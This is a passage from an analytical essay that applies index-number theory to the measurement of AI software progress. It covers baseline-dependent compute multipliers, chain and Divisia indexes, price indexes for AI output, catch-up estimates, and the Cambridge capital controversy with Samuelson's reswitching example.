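The geometric mean, 1,145, is also a correct multiplier, but for a performance level between the other two. Konüs proved a similar result for consumers, that there is always an intermediate bundle whose true index lies between the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes. Diewert recommends averaging the two indexes when they are not too far apart. Here the two multipliers differ tenfold, so the average alone omits most of what a forecaster needs to know.

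Later work dropped the assumption of constant returns but still needed a baseline. In *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers*, Caves, Christensen and Diewert (1982) studied Malmquist indexes, which compare two producers using one producer's technology as the reference. For the translog production function, a flexible type, they found that a Törnqvist productivity index, after a correction for scale, equals the mean of the two Malmquist indexes. The result therefore still depends on both reference technologies.

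### Growth rates that depend on the baseline

Changing the baseline can change the measured rate of progress as well as the total. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, all using the same method but each trained with more compute than the last. The compute multiplier of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against dense Transformers.

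The 63 per cent comes entirely from larger budgets, which widen the Transformer's lead. The rate also depends on which model's budget follows the historical trend. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the compute of notable models. With the rounded loss curves, the multiplier grows by 48 per cent a year if the LSTM's budget follows that trend and by 73 per cent if the Transformer's does.

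Using a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule as the baseline gives yet another rate. The gain from correcting that rule grows with the older model's budget. If that budget rises from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP at the same pace, the formula for the gain implies growth of about 66 per cent a year, again without any new invention.

The 0 per cent figure depends on the assumption that mixtures of experts always save a factor of 2. If the saving instead grows with compute, as the fits by Krajewski, Tian and their colleagues imply, the rate against dense Transformers is 9 to 15 per cent a year at the historical pace. That is still far below the rate against LSTMs.

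Including the effect of growing compute budgets can nearly double the measured pace of progress. Using totals from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 with rising compute to a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first calculation and every 13 months in the second.

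The right reference level depends on the question, so Mitchell's objection to a universal formula applies here. For example, Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters worry that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To judge how quickly better software would erode the limit, they need to know the gains available to a run of 10^24 FLOP. A rate that includes the benefits of moving to 10^26 FLOP would make the limit look weaker than it is.

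### Old units and new units

Davidson faced the same problem in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a post about how fast AI could improve itself. The post gives two ways to fit 30 years of AI progress into one year: efficiency gains of 30 orders of magnitude, or a major paradigm shift that brings enormous progress without much more effective compute.

A reader found the second possibility confusing. Effective compute is the amount of compute the old paradigm would need for the same performance, so any gain in capability should raise it by definition. The reader wondered whether Davidson meant that effective compute was infinite, because no amount of compute would let the old paradigm catch up.

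Davidson replied that the answer depends on which paradigm one measures in. In his example, a new paradigm gains as much capability from each doubling of compute as today's systems gain from a thousandfold increase. Progress could then exceed ten orders of magnitude when measured in the old paradigm's units but be "just a couple" in the new paradigm's.

In Davidson's example, one doubling in the new paradigm is worth three orders of magnitude in the old. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so one order of magnitude in new units equals about ten in old units. This conversion rate is the ratio of exponents again, which is 1.39 for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

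The reader and Davidson are both right in their own units, but a forecast has to use the same units throughout. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from its limits when AI can fully automate AI research. It counts each order of magnitude as a year of progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If the 6 orders of magnitude at the low end were in the new paradigm's units, they would equal about 60 years of progress at the recent pace. The post acknowledges that architectures with more favourable scaling could make its estimates too conservative.

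For its feedback loop, the post measures software by its usefulness to AI research rather than by training compute. Software doubles when an improvement is as useful to that research as running twice as many copies of the AI. The post assumes that software measured this way has recently doubled every three months, although it puts the doubling time for training efficiency at six months. The definition suits a model of research labour, but converting a cleverer system into an equivalent number of copies requires what the post calls "speculative assumptions".

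The infinite case also has a counterpart in price indexes. Suppose the new method in the two-task example can prove theorems and the old one can't at any budget. A Laspeyres index leaves out theorem proving because it wasn't in the old bundle. A Paasche index includes it, but has to use the compute the old method would need to prove a theorem, which is infinite. Economists sometimes handle new consumer goods with a reservation price, the price just high enough that nobody would have bought the good. This would give a finite answer here, but it depends on what the ability would have been worth to people, which can't be inferred from the compute needed to match it.

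### What chaining fixes

Forecasters could avoid comparing 2026 systems directly with LSTMs by using a chain index, which links comparisons of neighbouring periods, each with updated weights. They would compare each year's methods with the previous year's at the budgets of the time, then multiply the results. The economist David Champernowne proposed a chain index for capital in the 1950s, and national statisticians now use chaining routinely. The United States moved its national accounts to a chained Fisher index in 1996, and Britain began updating its weights every year in 2003.

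Chaining removes the false progress in the series of identical Transformers. Each model uses the same method as the one before, so every link equals 1 and measured software progress is zero, however the budget changes. New tasks can enter the index once two neighbouring methods can both do them, which avoids many infinite costs.

Neighbouring methods also tend to have similar loss curves, which brings the two possible multipliers closer together. For the retro and modern Transformers, the ratio of exponents is only 1.04, so a gain of 2 with the old budget fixed becomes only about 2.1 with the new budget fixed. But a rare, large change of architecture is still one large link, and updating the index every month would not have created intermediate steps between the LSTM and the Transformer.

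The Divisia index, devised by the French economist François Divisia in the 1920s, is the limit of a chain index as the links become infinitely short:

$$\frac{d \ln P_D}{dt} = \sum s_i(t)\, \frac{d \ln p_i}{dt}$$

The weights *s_i*(*t*) are the shares of spending at each moment. Oulton regards the Divisia index as the ideal that practical indexes should approximate. It always passes the product test, and statisticians can combine goods into groups and then combine the groups without changing the answer. The Fisher index lacks this second property. For AI, a forecaster using a Divisia index could calculate separate indexes for architecture and data, then combine them consistently.

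### How path dependence returns

A Divisia index can depend on the route between two situations even when the start and end points are the same. *Divisia index numbers* (Hulten, 1973) shows that to avoid this, the weights must all be slopes of a single underlying function, so that the index measures how far that function has risen. Similarly, a hiker who goes from a valley to a summit gains the same height by any path, because every place on the mountain has one altitude. For consumer prices, the function exists only if preferences are homothetic. For output, constant returns to scale are sufficient.

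The software version of the Divisia index weights each small improvement by its current exchange rate with compute:

$$d \ln A = \sum \frac{\partial \ln F / \partial s_i}{\partial \ln F / \partial \ln C}\; ds_i$$

*F* is performance, *C* is compute and *s_i* are the software components. If these exchange rates change with *C*, the total depends on when developers adopt each improvement. In the earlier invented formula, one architecture improvement raises the exponent on compute from 0.05 to 0.06. Adopting it gradually at a constant budget multiplies the index by *C*^0.182, which is about 1,900 at 10^18 FLOP and 24,000 at 10^24. Smaller steps would not remove this dependence, because the calculation already uses infinitely small ones.

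The same thing happens with measured loss curves. Two hypothetical laboratories both begin with an LSTM trained on 10^16 FLOP and end with a Transformer trained on 10^22. One switches to the Transformer before enlarging its training runs, and the other switches afterward. Each switch is one link in a chain, and a Fisher-type link takes the geometric mean of the two multipliers at the current budget. This gives a software gain of about 10 for the early adopter and about 1,050 for the late adopter. The laboratories end with identical systems and the same growth in compute, but their effective compute differs by a factor of about 100.

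Path dependence causes chain drift, in which an index fails to return to 1 after everything has gone back to its starting point. Suppose the late adopter cuts its budget to 10^16 FLOP and goes back to the LSTM. The link for this step divides the index by about 10, leaving a hundredfold software gain even though the laboratory has its original method and budget. Oulton notes that chains built from the Laspeyres, Paasche, Fisher or Törnqvist formula can all drift once there are enough links. Price statisticians see drift when shop prices fall for a sale and then recover, and it is the main reason they advise against monthly chaining.

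AI methods rarely get worse over time, but model sizes rise and fall as companies release large models, then small cheap ones, then large ones again. If a statistician chains these releases by date, different links will measure improvements at very different scales, and the product of the links may depend on the order of the releases.

Chaining changes what a unit of effective compute can do, even on a path that never reverses. On the published curves, ten times more effective compute lowers the reducible loss by about 14 per cent with LSTMs and about 19 per cent with Transformers. In Davidson's hypothetical paradigm, the change would be far larger. A takeoff model that estimates capability from the chained total would therefore need a new conversion after each such shift.

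Balk (2005), in *Divisia price and quantity indices*, found that every index comparing two periods is equivalent to a Divisia-type integral along some path. A forecaster who compares the endpoints directly, instead of chaining comparisons through the periods in between, still implicitly assumes a path.

One way economists limit these problems is to use multilateral indexes, which compare many periods at once. Diewert and Shimizu report that these indexes largely eliminate chain drift. But they can still work badly when products appear and disappear, and statisticians must decide how to join each new set of results to the old series. The problem of new products is severe in AI, because the most interesting new abilities are often the ones that older methods lack.

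Oulton's earlier paper instead holds the standard of living fixed and corrects the chain index for the way spending shares change with income. This requires far less data than estimating consumer demand in full. He applied the method to 70 groups of British goods and services from 1974 to 2004, and found that the choice of reference year had a significant effect even during the low inflation after 1990. The equivalent for AI would be to choose a reference performance level and measure how each improvement's gain changes with scale. That would remove path dependence, but a different reference level would give a different series.

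## Weighting unlike improvements by prices or by judgement

An index needs weights because unlike improvements have no common unit. In the earlier two-task example, a new method cut the cost of translation by a factor of 10 and the cost of bug fixing by a factor of 2. The overall gain could be anywhere from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10, depending on how much weight each task gets.

National accountants take their weights from markets. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) describes GDP as a measure built from the quantities people buy and sell and the prices they pay. In a competitive market, people keep buying something until the last unit is only just worth its price, and firms keep producing it until the price only just covers the cost of the last unit. The ratio of two prices therefore roughly reflects both how much the two things are worth relative to each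 other and how much they cost to make relative to each other, so statisticians don't have to judge either themselves.

When forecasters combine AI gains by compute alone, compute takes the place of money. In the example, people using the new method run ten translations for every bug fix, and translation takes two-thirds of the compute. Suppose they pay $1 for a translation and $40 for a bug fix. Translation is then only a fifth of their spending. Weighted geometric means of the two gains, first with the compute shares and then with the spending shares, are

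$$10^{2/3} \times 2^{1/3} \approx 5.8 \qquad\qquad 10^{1/5} \times 2^{4/5} \approx 2.8$$

The two sets of weights agree only if the price of each task is the same multiple of its compute.

Measuring a gain in compute also requires a test of performance, which has its own weights. Loss gives every token in the test text equal weight, whether or not anyone would pay for better predictions of it. A composite benchmark gives each part the weight its designers chose.

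### A price-weighted measure of AI output

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tried to measure American AI output the way national accountants measure other industries. They started with the electricity that AI data centres use, converted it into hours of work for each type of chip, and multiplied those hours by rental prices. This put spending on AI compute at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Physical compute grew faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar. They assumed that developers split the compute equally between inference and research, including training.

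To turn spending on inference into a quantity of output, they needed a price index for AI of constant quality. They used data from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Demirer and colleagues collected prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. They sorted the models into tiers by score on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, and recorded the lowest price in each tier. Over two years, the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000.

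Korinek and McKelvey compared the lowest price in each tier with the previous month's, combined the changes with a Fisher index and chained the months together. Prices per token (word-fragment) fell by 97 per cent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens each year. But responses to benchmark questions also grew 2.2-fold a year, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as many responses (35/2.2), and the price per response fell by 94 per cent a year. Korinek and McKelvey note that in conventional statistics a quality-adjusted fall of 20 to 30 per cent a year counts as an outlier.

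For training, they applied Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms make training roughly three times as efficient each year to physical compute, and used no market price of output. This half of their measure is therefore effective compute under another name, and it has all of that estimate's problems with scale and baseline.

The table gives the published growth rates as yearly multiples.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
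|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 2.45 | 2.42 |
| Physical compute | 3.12 | 3.14 |
| Quality-adjusted inference | 39.0 | 38.5 |
| Quality-adjusted training | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Total AI output | 23.9 | 23.7 |

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that total output grew by 2,290 per cent in 2024 and 2,271 per cent in 2025. They weighted inference and training by their shares of spending, but they derived those shares by assuming, on anecdotal evidence, that compute was split equally between the two. If training and research took three-quarters of the compute, the same method would give growth of about 1,540 per cent in 2024. The index was designed to take its weights from the market, but the weights of its two largest components still depend on a judgement.

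The total also depends on the type of average used. The published total of 23.9 is the arithmetic mean of 39.0 and 8.8. If each component had half the spending in both years, a Fisher index of the two would equal their geometric mean, 18.5, or growth of 1,750 per cent.

Korinek and McKelvey also calculated an "AI GDP", treating the AI sector as a separate economy that buys electricity and labour from the human economy and sells it services. For 2025 it was $251 billion at current prices but $31 trillion at 2023 prices, more than the whole American economy produced in 2023. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the larger figure mostly reflects how far the price of a fixed score has fallen. Korinek and McKelvey warn that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. If the quality gains had passed in full into final goods, they would have added at most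 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that official statistics are yet missing anything large enough to change the headline numbers.

### The first month of a new capability

A new top tier enters the index only in the month after it appears, because a monthly comparison needs two prices. Suppose a model with a record score goes on sale in April and no other price changes. The index for April stays the same, although buyers can now get something they couldn't have bought in March at any price. If a rival matches the model in June at half the price, the index includes that saving. The index therefore measures how quickly a capability gets cheaper but leaves out the gain from its becoming available.

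This new-goods problem is older than AI. Korinek and McKelvey cite the economist Jerry Hausman, who found that American statisticians overstated telephone inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones.

Economists can estimate the missing gain with a reservation price. Suppose the new tier takes 20 per cent of spending in its first month and its reservation price is three times its launch price. A Törnqvist index averages the old share of zero with the new share of 20 per cent, so the tier has a weight of 0.1. The missing gain is a factor of

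$$3^{0.1} \approx 1.12$$

Two such launches a year would add about 25 per cent, which is small compared with a 16-fold gain. If the new tier took half of all spending and had a reservation price a thousand times its launch price, the missing factor would be 1,000^0.25, or 5.6. But statisticians have to estimate the reservation price from demand, and Demirer and colleagues describe their estimates of how demand responds to prices as preliminary.

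### Whether equal scores mean equal quality

The tier method assumes that models in the same tier are equally good, but buyers don't treat them that way. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with the same score, yet in December 2025 they processed only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter. Either closed models do something better that the score doesn't measure, or buyers care about things such as privacy, reputation and customer support.

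The lowest price in a tier can fall much further than the average price people pay. Suppose a closed model costs $10 per million tokens, and an open model with the same score arrives at $1. The lowest price falls by 90 per cent. If a quarter of the usage moves to the open model, the average price paid falls by 22.5 per cent. A statistician who considered the two models different products would record no fall that month.

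In the OpenRouter data, the average price paid stayed close to $1 per million tokens of input during 2025, while the median score of the models people used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. The price divided by the score therefore fell by about 32 per cent, while the lowest price at a fixed score fell by 97 per cent.

This may explain much of the gap between two groups of economists' estimates. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) also divide token prices by a capability score, but they use the launch prices of leading models. Their co-author Haskel (2026) reports in a public summary, *Our AI work*, that quality-adjusted prices fell by 30 per cent, presumably per year, and compares this to the falling price of computer hardware in the 1990s and 2000s. A 30 per cent fall means that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much, whereas Korinek and McKelvey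 find that it buys 16 times as much.

Dividing by a score also requires a stronger assumption than using the score to sort models into tiers. Division treats a model that scores 0.60 as twice as good as one that scores 0.30, but Demirer and colleagues warn that a point at one end of the scale may not be worth the same as a point at the other. Tiers assume only that models with equal scores are equally good. Korinek and McKelvey's method is better in that respect, but it follows the cheapest seller in a market where most customers buy from someone else.

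Another gap in the price data is that the lowest prices are for input tokens. Output tokens typically cost about three times as much, and the ratio is higher for more capable models. Korinek and McKelvey's correction for longer answers accounts for the number of output tokens but not for any change in their price relative to input tokens.

### Price changes without better software

Even a perfect price index would not isolate the effect of software. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2024, inference output grew 39-fold and physical compute 3.12-fold, so output per unit of compute grew 12.5-fold, compared with 2.8-fold for training. Better software for running models may explain part of the difference, but so may anything else that lowers prices.

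Competition may explain part of the fall in prices. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from 2 to 8 in three years. The threefold yearly gain that Hans Gundlach and colleagues found for running finished models allows for competition. They started from a five- to tenfold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. To control for competition, they then looked only at open models, and they divided the result by the fall in hardware prices.

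A price index can also miss progress when profit margins rise. Korinek and McKelvey assume that margins stayed roughly constant, relying on *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). But *Don't get used to cheap AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's margin rose from −94 per cent in 2024 to about +40 per cent in 2025. If these are gross margins, the cost of serving customers fell from $1.94 to about $0.60 per dollar of revenue, a 3.2-fold drop that a price index would have missed. How much this matters for the tier index is unclear, because the cheapest model in a tier usually comes from another company.

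Prices can rise while software improves. OpenAI doubled its token prices with GPT-5.5, according to Digital Today, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a chip shortage will make access to the best models more expensive. Average prices can also fall because customers choose weaker models. Fortune (2026) reports that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, while the leading models' share of usage dropped from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. Sorting models into tiers keeps a shift to weaker models from distorting a price index, but it doesn't correct for prices that rise while software improves.

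*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation is the main reason inference at a fixed quality keeps getting cheaper. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them reach scores that used to require a large model. If so, the price of the small model leaves out much of what it took to create it, and prices would fall more slowly if developers stopped training larger models to distill from. Korinek and McKelvey count training as investment and the cheaper tokens as later output, as is normal in national accounts. But a forecaster who multiplied the fall in price by the growth in training compute would double count, as in the DistilBERT example.

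### Weights chosen by judgement

Some uses of AI have no market price. A developer that runs an unreleased AI system in its own laboratory doesn't sell the system's work to anyone, and this work matters most to models of AI takeoff. So forecasters who want an overall rate of progress have to choose the weights themselves.

An estimate published in December 2025 did this for "catch-up" progress, the rate at which the training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. Its author set thresholds at every fifth point on the Intelligence Index. For each threshold, the author found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Across the twelve thresholds with enough models to fit a line, the yearly gains ranged from 2-fold at a score of 50 to about 30,000-fold at 45.

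The published range of 16- to 60-fold a year comes from averaging these twelve slopes in two ways. The lower figure is the median. The upper figure is a weighted average, with weights the author calls subjective: 8 or 9 for most thresholds, 5 for the two lowest and 0 for the three highest. Other averages of the same slopes give very different results.

| Average of the yearly gains | Result |
|---|---|
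| Median | 16 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 30 |
| Geometric mean, subjective weights | 57 |
| Geometric mean, subjective weights, without the threshold at 45 | 25 |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 2,532 |

The subjective weights mostly reflect how much the author trusted each slope. The three highest thresholds got no weight because each had only two models, released less than two months apart. This is a sensible way to reduce statistical noise, but the weights in a price index reflect how much each item matters to buyers. The subjective weights exclude the most advanced capabilities, which may well be the most valuable.

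Weighting by usage would not have fixed the estimate. The median token on OpenRouter in December 2025 came from a model that scored about 44 on a slightly different version of the same index, so usage weights would put a lot of weight near the threshold at 45, which has the least believable slope. That slope is so steep partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached the threshold first, with a very large training run, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, though algorithms had not improved that much in a week. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a gain of more than 3,000-fold a year, so that outlier explains only part of the steepness.

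The author's own overall estimate was a 20-fold gain a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The median of 16 matches Korinek and McKelvey's 16 by coincidence, since it measures the saving in operations to train a model, while theirs measures the saving in dollars to run one. The author also applied the threshold method to token prices, which can be compared more fairly with Korinek and McKelvey's price index. This gave a gain of 37-fold a year at the median and 82-fold with subjective weights, while their index gave 35-fold before the correction for longer answers.

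The catch-up estimate deliberately includes distillation, because later developers can learn from earlier models. It is therefore useful for judging how quickly a capability will spread to developers with less compute. It is less suitable as the software factor in effective compute, which should measure how much more capable the best models could become on a given budget.

It also leaves out inference costs, and its own test case shows how much they can matter. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after the same company's Qwen2.5-72B, scored somewhat higher and took about one-eleventh of the compute to train. But because it reasons at length before answering, it produced about 60 million output tokens on the benchmark, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. By the author's estimate, a customer would pay about $38 to run the benchmark with the new model, about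 11 times the $3.40 it would cost with the old one.

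## The Cambridge dispute over measuring capital

Statisticians can use market prices to add up unlike things, but those prices may depend on what the total was meant to explain. This happens with capital, the machines, buildings and unfinished goods that an economy uses in production. Many economists had used the quantity of capital to explain the rate of interest. But the obvious way to add a lorry to a blast furnace is by value, and the value of each depends on that rate.

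Joan Robinson's 1953 complaint about the units of capital started an argument that lasted about twenty years. Her allies Piero Sraffa and Luigi Pasinetti worked at the University of Cambridge in England, and her chief opponents, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Cohen and Harcourt (2003) argue in *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* that the questions remain open, although most economists who remember the dispute think it was a fuss over something minor.

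### Three claims from a one-good economy

Robinson criticised the aggregate production function, *Q* = *f*(*L*, *K*), which gives an economy's output from its total labour and total capital. Economists can count labour in hours if all workers are alike, but capital has no such natural unit unless the economy has only one good.

Suppose that good is corn, which people can either eat or plant, and that yearly output after replacing the seed is

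$$Q = \sqrt{L \times K}$$

With 100 workers and 2,500 bushels of seed, output is 500 bushels a year. One more bushel of seed would add about 0.1 bushels, so competition sets the interest rate at 10 per cent. The owners of the seed receive 250 bushels and the workers share the other 250. With 10,000 bushels of seed, output doubles to 1,000, another bushel would add only 0.05, and the interest rate falls to 5 per cent.

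Samuelson later gave the name "parables" to three claims that hold in such an economy. The first is that the interest rate reflects a technical fact, the extra output from one more unit of capital. The second is that more capital per worker goes with a lower interest rate, a higher ratio of capital to output and higher sustainable consumption. The third is that the division of income between workers and owners depends on how scarce and productive labour and capital are.

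The third claim mattered politically. The American economist John Bates Clark wrote in 1891 that each social class receives, under natural law, what it contributes to output. Robinson thought profits came from ownership, which gives capitalists the legal right and the economic power to take a share of what others produce. Clark's argument would fail if the parables did not hold outside the corn economy.

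### Adding machines by value

An economist can value a machine by what it cost to make or by the present value of what it will earn. Both methods add up money paid or received at different times, so both need an interest rate. In a settled equilibrium, where everyone has long expected the prices that now prevail, the two methods give the same value.

A tractor might take 110 hours of labour just before delivery, and a boat 100 hours two years before delivery, after which the timber has to season. If capital is measured as labour plus interest, the tractor counts as 110 hours at any interest rate. The boat counts as 100 hours at zero interest, 110.25 at 5 per cent and 121 at 10 per cent. The boat is therefore less capital than the tractor at zero interest and more at 10 per cent, although neither has physically changed.

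The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had seen the difficulty half a century earlier. Harcourt (1972), in *Search for a Will-O’-The-Wisp*, quotes a letter of 1905 in which Wicksell accepted that the productivity of capital explains interest for an individual but denied that it does so for a whole society. A single firm can take the prices of machines as given, but a theory of the whole economy has to explain those prices.

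Economists now distinguish two Wicksell effects. A price Wicksell effect is a change in the value of the same physical capital when the interest rate changes, like the boat's rise from 100 hours to 121. A real Wicksell effect is a change in the value of capital because firms have switched to a different technique. To isolate the real effect, economists compare two techniques at an interest rate where both are equally profitable. The wage and the interest rate are then the same for both, so revaluation can't account for the difference in the value of their capital.

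The circularity alone does not refute the parables. The Australian economist Trevor Swan and others replied that simultaneous equations can determine the interest rate and the value of capital together. Harcourt considers this reply unfair to Robinson, who knew the difference between an equilibrium condition and a cause. If the two are determined together, the quantity of capital can no longer explain the interest rate on its own. The equations also leave open whether more capital goes with a lower interest rate, and Robinson's side eventually produced its best evidence on that question.

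### Champernowne's chain index

Robinson proposed measuring capital in labour time, as in the example of the tractor and the boat. David Champernowne accepted her reasoning but disliked the result that identical equipment could count as different amounts of capital. Solow also remarked that two identical plants are equivalent from the point of view of production.

Champernowne's chain index keeps real differences between techniques and removes revaluations. Harcourt works through his example with rounded figures. Four workers can use one of several outfits of equipment. The first lets them produce 10 units of a consumption good a year, the second 12 and the third 14. At 20 per cent interest, the first two outfits are equally profitable, and their values in labour time are 20 and 28. At 10 per cent, the second and third are equally profitable, and their values are 25 and 36. The second outfit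 has lost value, from 28 to 25, only because the interest rate is lower. Champernowne linked the two ratios:

$$20 \;:\; 28 \;:\; 28 \times \tfrac{36}{25} \approx 40$$

With capital measured this way, the economy looks like the corn economy again. Going from the first outfit to the second takes 8 more units of capital and adds 2 units of output, or 0.25 for each unit of capital. Going from the second to the third takes 12 and also adds 2, or about 0.17 each, so returns diminish. Between the first two outfits, output follows the formula

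$$Q = 1.25\,L + 0.25\,K$$

The 1.25 is the wage both outfits can pay at an interest rate of 20 per cent. The 0.25 is a year's interest on a unit of capital, which costs 1.25 units of the consumption good. Each coefficient equals what the market pays, as in the textbook.

The index works only under two conditions. As the interest rate falls, a technique that firms have abandoned must never become the cheapest again. And when two techniques are equally profitable, firms must choose the one with more output and more capital per worker at a slightly lower interest rate. In an appendix, Champernowne discussed cases that break these conditions, but their importance became clear only after Sraffa published *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* in 1960.

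Even when both conditions hold, the statistician must already know the interest rate at which each pair of techniques is equally profitable. The index can therefore describe how capital, output and interest move together, but it doesn't measure capital independently of prices. Sraffa asked what use a quantity of capital was if it depended on the interest rate and so could not help determine that rate.

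### Two ways of making champagne

Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*, gave the simplest example of how the conditions can fail. It needs only labour, time and free grapes. In technique *a*, 7 units of labour make brandy, which turns into champagne two periods after the work is done. In technique *b*, 2 units of labour make grape juice three periods before the champagne is ready, and 6 more units shake the wine one period before. With a wage of 1 and compound interest at rate *r* per period, the costs of one unit of champagne are

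$$a:\ 7(1+r)^2 \qquad\qquad b:\ 2(1+r)^3 + 6(1+r)$$

To find where the costs are equal, divide both by 1 + *r* and rearrange:

$$2(1+r)^2 - 7(1+r) + 6 = 0$$

The solutions are 1 + *r* = 1.5 and 1 + *r* = 2, so the two techniques cost the same at interest rates of 50 and 100 per cent.

| Interest rate | Cost with *a* | Cost with *b* | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | *a* |
| 25% | 10.94 | 11.41 | *a* |
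| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | *b* |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | *a* |

At zero interest only the amount of labour matters, so *a* is cheaper, with 7 units against *b*'s 8. At moderate rates *b* is cheaper, because most of its labour costs accrue interest for one period while all of *a*'s accrue it for two. At very high rates, compound interest over three periods on *b*'s first 2 units makes *a* cheaper again. This return to an abandoned technique is called reswitching. Because of it, nobody can rank the two techniques by "capital intensity" in a way that predicts which one firms will use at a given interest rate.

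An example with 56 workers shows the effect on the quantity of capital. They produce 8 units of champagne per period with *a* and 7 with *b*. Under competition, all output that doesn't go to wages goes to interest, so dividing the interest by the interest rate gives the value of capital (here, brandy, juice and wine on their way to becoming champagne). At an interest rate of 100 per cent, a unit of champagne costs 28 units of labour, so the 56 workers together earn 2 units of champagne. With *a*, the other 6 units are interest, so the capital is worth 6 units. The following figures, calculated from Samuelson's cost formulas, are in units of champagne.

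| Interest rate | Technique | Output | Wages | Interest paid | Value of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150% | *a* | 8 | 1.28 | 6.72 | 4.48 |
| Just above 100% | *a* | 8 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Just below 100% | *b* | 7 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Just above 50% | *b* | 7 | 3.56 | 3.44 | 6.89 |
| Just below 50% | *a* | 8 | 3.56 | 4.44 | 8.89 |
| 10% | *a* | 8 | 6.61 | 1.39 | 13.88 |

Capital per worker is lower when the interest rate is just below 100 per cent than when it is just above, at 5 units instead of 6. Economists call this capital reversal. Output and consumption are also lower, at 7 instead of 8, as is the ratio of capital to output, at 0.71 instead of 0.75. These differences contradict the second parable. They also undermine the third, because capital is both scarcer and cheaper at the lower rate.

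That fall from 6 to 5 is a real Wicksell effect. So is the rise from 6.89 to 8.89 at 50 per cent, which is in the direction the parable predicts. The changes between the switches are price effects. For instance, the same stock of juice and wine gains 38 per cent in value as the rate falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

Champernowne's index also fails. If technique *a* has an index of 6 at interest rates above 100 per cent, the link at 100 per cent gives *b* an index of 5. When *a* comes back into use at 50 per cent, the link there multiplies this by 8.89/6.89, giving *a* an index of 6.45. The same brandy-making process now counts as 7.5 per cent more capital. This is the chain drift that troubles price statisticians, although here the interest rate has only fallen.

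Technique *b* is never more than about 1 per cent cheaper than *a*, yet switching to it at an interest rate of 100 per cent reduces capital by a sixth. A firm that chose wrongly would hardly notice, but an economist who used total capital to predict the interest rate would predict a change in the wrong direction.

### Comparing economies and changing one

Robinson cared less about reswitching than her allies did, and in 1975 she published "The Unimportance of Reswitching". Her deeper objection was to reading a table like the one above as a description of how one economy changes over time. Each row describes a separate economy in which people have long expected the interest rate they face and have made all their past investments accordingly. An economy whose cellars hold juice and wine can't immediately become one with brandy. It has to use up its old stocks and make new ones, and in the meantime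 prices and expectations will change, as perhaps will the state the economy ends up in.

She compared the rows to still photographs and said economists could not run them through a projector to get a moving picture of growth. Champernowne had hoped they could if growth was slow and the photographs were close together. Swan shared that hope, which Harcourt calls an act of faith.

Robinson's criticism also applied to her own side. Garegnani and other followers of Sraffa defended comparisons between long-settled positions, and Cohen and Harcourt report that she fell out with them over it. She did not offer a worked-out alternative. Backhouse (2014), in *MIT and the Other Cambridge*, points out that neither she nor Sraffa had a formal model of how an economy moves from one position to another, which Samuelson and Solow insisted on having.

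### Solow, Swan and the surrogate production function

Solow accepted much of Robinson's technical point as soon as he understood it. According to Backhouse, he told the economist Harry Johnson in 1953 that he couldn't follow a word of her paper, and a month later, after Johnson had explained it, that he thought he saw what she was driving at. In his published reply, Solow found that different machines can be combined into one quantity only if the trade-offs between them meet Leontief's separability condition, which he expected to hold "only in very special cases". He also thought Robinson had picked the wrong difficulty. In his view, capital is hard to analyze because today's machines were built on past guesses about an uncertain future, which a theory that assumes perfect foresight leaves out.

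Solow defended the aggregate production function on empirical grounds. In 1957 he used it to estimate how much of the growth in output per worker came from more capital and how much from technical progress. He treated the data as if they came from an economy with only one good, but maintained that only models with many capital goods could give rigorous results.

The champagne example does not refute Solow's position, because he never claimed that the parables hold everywhere. He needed them to hold well enough in the economies he studied. Whether they did is a question of fact that a good statistical fit does not settle by itself.

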